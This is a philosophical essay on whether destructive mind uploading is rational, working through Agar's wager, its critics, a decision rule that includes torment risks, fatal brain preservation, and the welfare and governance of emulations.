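Agar models his argument on Pascal's wager, which holds that people who doubt God's existence should try to believe, because they could gain an eternity in paradise and would lose only some time in church. Agar's version starts from a disagreement between Ray Kurzweil, who thinks computers will one day have conscious thoughts, and John Searle, who thinks they never will. Searle imagines a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook. People outside the room take him for a native speaker, although he understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle thinks a computer running a program understands no more than the man does.

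Someone who is offered destructive uploading then faces four possible outcomes:

| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with any improvements that leave your brain intact | You live, with the same improvements, and have avoided death |
| Upload | You live, with far greater improvements | You are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you |

The argument runs:

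1. Nobody who is offered uploading can be certain that Searle is wrong.
2. If he is right, people who upload lose a long and excellent life.
3. If he is wrong, they gain only a little more than they would have had anyway.
4. So even a modest chance that Searle is right makes the expected loss larger than the expected gain.
5. So it is irrational to upload.

Agar thinks that a 20% chance of Searle being right is enough, and perhaps less.

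The second premise is false of most people alive today, who will die within decades whatever they do. Agar expects medicine to change this before uploading arrives. He borrows the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea of "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year of research adds more than a year to people's lives. De Grey thinks anyone alive then could expect to live about a thousand years. Agar's argument requires only that longer biological lives come before uploading, which he thinks likely because uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain. The typical candidate would then be healthy and would risk losing centuries of life.

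For the third premise, Agar compares two lottery tickets. One gives a one-in-ten chance of $1 million and the other a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Each is worth $100,000 on average, but most people would rather have the first, because a million dollars already buys many of the things they want. Improvements to a living brain would likewise satisfy many desires, such as staying healthy, learning languages and playing better bridge. An uploaded mind could do far more, but few people now want anything that requires it. Uploading might also cause a person to lose the desires they have now. Most parents would be appalled to learn that in a few years they would no longer care what happened to their children, even if they would also be much cleverer.

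The argument depends on how much better life as an upload would be. If someone has an 80% chance of surviving and gets nothing otherwise, uploading is the better bet on average when life as an upload is worth more than 1/0.8, or 1.25, times the life they give up. Agar's 20% risk of not surviving is therefore reason enough to refuse only if successful uploading makes life less than 25% better, or if people should avoid such a risk even when the average outcome favors taking it.

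The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that Agar can know this. In an example of his described by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, people choose between a certain £1 million and a 1% chance of £150 million. Most would take the million, but someone who already had many millions might well gamble. People who had lived for centuries with improved brains would also have a great deal already, and might badly want what only uploading could add. Levy argues that Agar judges the benefits of uploading from our position but its costs from theirs.

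Agar answers that an enormously expanded mind might lose its individuality and have values that we would find alien. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) points out that an upload need not expand like that. But a healthy person with centuries ahead of her would gain little from becoming an upload that stayed recognisably human, so this reply helps Agar more than Levy.

Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, also objects to the principle behind the argument. Agar had written that the wager requires only a nonzero chance that Searle is right, but by that standard nobody could cross a road. IEET also reports Levy's point that the standard would forbid the brain implants Agar prefers to uploading, since replacing one part of a brain might conceivably end consciousness.

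Agar concedes that probabilities matter, and appeals to what he calls epistemic modesty. If informed people with no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously that they may be right. He asks whether you would bet your life on physicalism, the view that everything is physical, to win a small sum of money. Agar is pretty sure that physicalism is true but would refuse the bet. Nearly everyone else would refuse too, but in large part because the prize is so small. Someone with a week to live might accept if the prize were forty more years.

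### A rule for someone who is dying

Agar grants that uploading could be rational for a terminally ill person, who has little to lose. Hauskeller thinks this exception covers nearly everyone. In a review quoted in an online discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, he objects that refusing is not a safe bet for people who are going to die anyway, and finds it odd that Agar, a critic of Kurzweil, has such faith in life extension.

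A more serious gap is that Agar's table leaves out the outcomes that are neither a good life nor death. Ruth might survive with terrible damage, or in the power of someone who wants to hurt her. A decision rule can include this if we count death as zero and measure everything else in years of good life. Uploading is then the better bet if

s × [(1 − t) × U − t × W] > R

where

- s is the chance that the upload is conscious and is Ruth,
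- U is the value of a decent life as an upload,
- t is the chance that her life is worse than death, if she survives,
- W is how bad that life would be, and
- R is the value of the biological life she gives up.

Suppose Ruth has six months left, so R is 0.5, and a decent life as an upload would be worth 50 years. If t is zero, she should accept any chance of survival above 1%. A healthy woman with 40 good years left would need a chance above 80%.

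Suppose someone might steal Ruth's file and torment her at a thousand times human speed for one calendar year. She would experience a thousand years of suffering, and if each of those years outweighs ten good ones, W is 10,000.

| Chance that Ruth survives (s) | Chance that surviving is terrible (t) | Average gain or loss from uploading, in good years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | +4.5 |
| 10% | 0.1% | +3.5 |
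| 10% | 1% | −5.6 |
| 50% | 1% | −25.8 |

When s is 10%, the answer changes when t is about one in 220, but nobody has evidence that could distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. The last row shows that a better chance of survival can make the gamble worse, because the thief can torment Ruth only if the upload is her. If the upload is somebody else, Ruth escapes, but she still has a strong moral reason not to create a person who might be tortured.

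A LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* cites the writer Gwern, who raises the possibility that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times. If a million copies were all continuations of Ruth and their suffering added up, a risk of one in 200 million would be enough to make her refuse. The rule is no longer useful at that point, and Levy's complaint applies again, because almost any action has some tiny chance of leading to something dreadful. Ruth could also imagine better outcomes as easily as worse ones. If a decent life as an upload were worth 1,000 years instead of 50, she should accept even a 1% chance of the single thief.

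She can do more about the worst case by limiting how long it could last. If a reliable safeguard stopped her program after one day of torment by her own clock, W would fall from 10,000 years to ten days, and the risk would hardly affect the sum.

The figures for survival have only a weak basis. Ruth might take the neuroscientists' median estimate of 40% that someone could in theory turn a well-preserved brain into an emulation with its memories, multiply it by the 27.5% of philosophers who favour the view that uploading is survival, and get 11%. But the 40% concerns what might someday be possible, not what her clinic can do, and the 27.5% only counts the philosophers who favour a view. Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*, reports a survey in which more than a quarter of US physicians found it at least somewhat plausible that preservation could allow future revival. Formosa Deportiva's reprint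 of *Afterlife* adds that the physicians' median estimate of the chance that preservation could keep enough information was 25.5%. Using that figure instead of the 40% lowers Ruth's chance to 7%, though the physicians, like the neuroscientists, have never seen a revival.

Splitting the question further could produce almost any answer, because a long enough chain of uncertain conditions always looks improbable. However, both 7% and 11% are far above the 1% Ruth needs when t is zero. The value of t can reverse the decision, and there is no comparable survey for it.

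One participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks that asking for the probability that you will "really go on" is confused. Parfit would partly agree, since he thinks that once Ruth knows all the other facts, she has nothing left to find out about whether the upload is her. She could replace that part of s with a measure of how much she cares about such a successor, but no evidence could show that the number she chose was wrong.

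### Dying early to save the brain

The clinic may want to upload Ruth before her six months are over, since a brain in better condition should make a better upload. In *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, Hayworth (2018) wants hospitals to offer terminal patients a procedure that pumps a deadly fixative through their blood vessels, in the hope that someone will emulate them decades or centuries later. The company Nectome took deposits for such a service in 2018 but, according to Costandi, still doesn't provide it. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* reports that the company called its method "100 percent fatal" and that a co-founder said it would be identical to physician-assisted suicide.

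Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* attributes a similar view to Anders Sandberg: uploading amounts to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success, because it will most likely destroy the original brain. This describes what the doctors would do, but not Ruth's aim, which is to stay alive.

In *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect*, Andrade and Campo Redondo (2023) think the difference in aim matters. The doctrine in their title holds that an act with a bad effect can be permissible if the person foresees the effect but doesn't intend it. They discuss Thomas Donaldson, a 46-year-old man with a brain tumour, who asked the California courts in 1989 to let doctors hasten his death and freeze his brain before the tumour destroyed it. They argue that if death means losing the information that makes up a person, Donaldson was not asking anyone to kill him. But that definition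 assumes a psychological view of survival, and on a biological view the doctors would have killed him, whatever he hoped for.

The courts refused. Doctors had expected Donaldson to die by 1993, but he lived until 2006. If he had won, he would have given up about seventeen years of life when he expected to lose about four. He couldn't have known this, and waiting was also risky. On Ruth's figures, if a year of tumour growth cut his chance of later survival from 10% to 8%, he would have lost 0.02 × 50 = 1 expected good year, the same as he gained by living through it.

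### Which mistakes could be undone

Nobody can put Ruth's brain back together once the clinic has sliced it, but some errors are still reversible. If the clinic finds that its software gave one type of neuron the wrong effect on others, it can correct the software and start again from the scan. If the detail was lost because a slice tore, the error is permanent. An upload that has run for an hour loses only that hour when the clinic starts again. After ten years, starting again either erases ten years of someone's life or adds a second person beside the first.

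Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which one is destroyed and then restored from its last backup, without the memories it has formed since. Backups protect an upload well against fires and crashes. But they don't help Ruth if she died when the clinic destroyed her brain, because they are then all copies of somebody else.

If uploading killed every patient, the clinic might never find out, because each death would look like a success. Surgeons abandon an operation when too many patients die, but the clinic would see no reason to stop, and enthusiasm would grow with every patient. Damage to memory or character would be easier to detect, because tests and families would notice some of it.

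A surgeon's mistake harms one patient, but an error in an uploading clinic's model of a neuron would harm everyone uploaded with it. If the clinic uploaded 200 people a year and the effects took five years to appear, a thousand people would have the fault before anyone knew. The clinic could then send them all the same correction in an afternoon, which no surgeon could do. But the correction would alter their minds, and some of them might have become attached to the way they were.

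An upload would be worst off if it suffered and couldn't do anything about it. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg warned that emulations might have rights and yet have "existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express their wishes. Some living patients are in the same position, but their bodies eventually fail, while a computer could keep an upload running for as long as someone paid for the electricity. Pausing the program would stop the suffering at once without destroying anything, but someone outside would have to notice the suffering, have the authority to act and want to.

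### Patients nobody may switch off

Sandberg expects early scans to be flawed and thinks we would have a duty to look after the brain-damaged emulations they produce. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his argument that if we may not pull the plug on a living person in a certain condition, we may not do it to an emulation in that condition. This could leave us with many emulated "patients" who need significant resources, have no realistic chance of a cure and don't help researchers improve the technology.

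The comparison with living patients gives more grounds for stopping or pausing a damaged upload than this suggests. Doctors in many countries may withdraw treatment that a patient has refused in advance, and an upload could have given the same instruction. Medicine also has nothing quite like a pause. If doctors could pause a patient who was in agony, without her ageing or feeling anything, and wake her fifty years later when they had a treatment, many families would ask them to. Sandberg is unsure whether researchers may store a damaged emulation and try to make a better one. Storing it seems much easier to justify than making another. A new run from Ruth's scan might work perfectly, but it wouldn't treat the upload in storage, and a clinic that had a healthy Ruth might lose interest in the stored one.

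In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for animals. Researchers should assume that an emulated animal may have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. Researchers could give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers or leave its pain system out of the model.

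This is a sensible rule when a precaution is easy to take, but it works least well for the emulations most likely to need it. A botched mouse emulation might suffer in ways that no living mouse does, so there would be no original to compare it with. An emulated mouse without a pain system would also be less complete, so tests on it would reveal less about whether the method was safe for Ruth. Treating emulations as the law treats living animals might not help them much, because, as Chomanski points out, the main US law on animal welfare excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most.

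Sandberg recommends giving human emulations the benefit of the doubt as well. If we wrongly assume that an upload feels pain, we waste some effort, whereas the opposite mistake could allow torture. When Ruth decides whether to stake her life on uploading, she can accept this and still doubt that the upload will feel anything. Caution means avoiding the worse mistake in both cases, so a clinic could consistently refuse to bet a patient's life on an upload being conscious and still treat every upload as if it were.

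### What precautions could achieve

The simplest precaution is for the clinic to preserve Ruth's brain but not slice it until animal trials have gone well. This would reduce the risk of distortion. But the fixative would already have stopped her brain permanently, so on a biological view the delay would come too late to save her. Waiting would also leave the decision to people who may never have met her.

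Gradual replacement addresses the fear that a scan ends one person and starts another, and it makes an accidental duplicate less likely. But it could divide the mind partway through, and it might hide the mind's gradual fading. Agar considers a trial much like Schneider's Chip Test, in which an implant takes over a patient's arithmetic and surgeons keep the removed tissue so that they can put it back. He doubts that she could tell whether multiplying 5 by 5 felt any different, since she would notice only the answer. He compares her to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name, except that she doesn't know the assistant is there. Keeping the tissue would at least make the early steps reversible, but a loss might go unnoticed, leaving no apparent reason to reverse them.

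Trials on animals could catch general faults and show whether scans preserve what an individual has learned. They wouldn't establish whether Ruth would survive, and they would largely shift the harm to animals. Gizmodo reports Sandberg's observation that researchers need accurate emulations before they can stop experimenting on living animals, but will probably need such experiments to make the emulations accurate.

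In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) consider who should be uploaded first, looking at how organisations chose the first American astronauts and the donors for the Human Genome Project. They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who is in their mental prime, has long been happy, dislikes conflict and cares about other people's welfare. They would exclude project staff and their relatives, who might feel pressured. Their main concern is everyone else's safety, because they expect the first upload to become far more intelligent than any human.

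Ruth is nine years too old to meet these criteria. If the scan is destructive, they would select the people with the most to lose, while the rule above favours the dying. A happy forty-year-old would be making a terrible bet by accepting a 10% chance of survival. But desperation makes a dying volunteer's consent less free, and if her upload is confused, researchers won't know whether the scan or the illness caused it. Perhaps the first volunteer should be someone dying of a disease that has spared the brain, who decided to be uploaded years earlier, while well. Choosing carefully protects the public from a dangerous upload and the volunteer from a rash decision, but it doesn't make the procedure any safer.

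Feygin and colleagues also want a training period, partly so that volunteers can think hard and withdraw in time. They worry that someone might regret the procedure when it is too late to undo it and ethical rules forbid switching off the emulation. Advance instructions could address some of these problems. Ruth could say how many copies the clinic may run, who may edit them, and when it must pause the program, for example if the upload screams for an hour or fails to recognise her husband. She could also require the clinic to wake the upload for ten minutes, ask whether it wants to go on, and ask again the next day.

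These instructions address the danger of being trapped, but unlike ordinary advance directives, they may apply to someone other than the person who wrote them. If the upload isn't Ruth, she has no more right to decide when its life should end than she has to decide for a stranger. If the upload is healthy and disagrees with her, its present wishes should surely prevail. Her instructions have the most authority when the upload can't speak for itself, but then the clinic still has to judge from outside whether it is suffering.

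Limits on copying make it less likely that Ruth will be duplicated or that Gwern's sadist will get a copy of her. But they conflict with the need for backups, since every file that would save her from a fire is another file to steal. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's proposals that emulations should have legal protection or own the hardware they run on, and that encryption or tamper-resistant machines might help. The clinic could also split the key to Ruth's file among five organisations so that any three could unlock it together. If each had an independent 5% chance of turning dishonest, the chance of at least three doing so would be about 0.1%. But the organisations might not be independent, and once the program is running, whoever controls the computer may no longer need the key.

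Chomanski doubts that any single authority could protect emulations, because the people enforcing the rules would be as selfish and ignorant as everybody else. Licensing boards might serve whoever had an interest in influencing them. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and sees little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. He prefers competition, in which emulations could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose their citizenship, and move if they were treated badly. Emulated animals can't do this, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, though he admits this would give those people a financial interest in finding abuse.

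Dispersed control addresses the abuse of power but doesn't fix any faults in the scan or the model. It would also fail the uploads that most need help, since a badly damaged mind can't earn a living or compare contracts. If uploading preserves identity, Ruth could sign with an agency before the scan, as Chomanski notes, but she would have to trust the agency to act for her afterwards, when she might never be able to complain.

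Leaving is also harder for an upload than for a person. Ruth can walk out of a bad hospital, but an upload moves to another company's computer by being copied, and the old company is supposed to delete its version. If it secretly keeps the file, another Ruth can wake up there after the first has escaped, remembering that she asked to leave.
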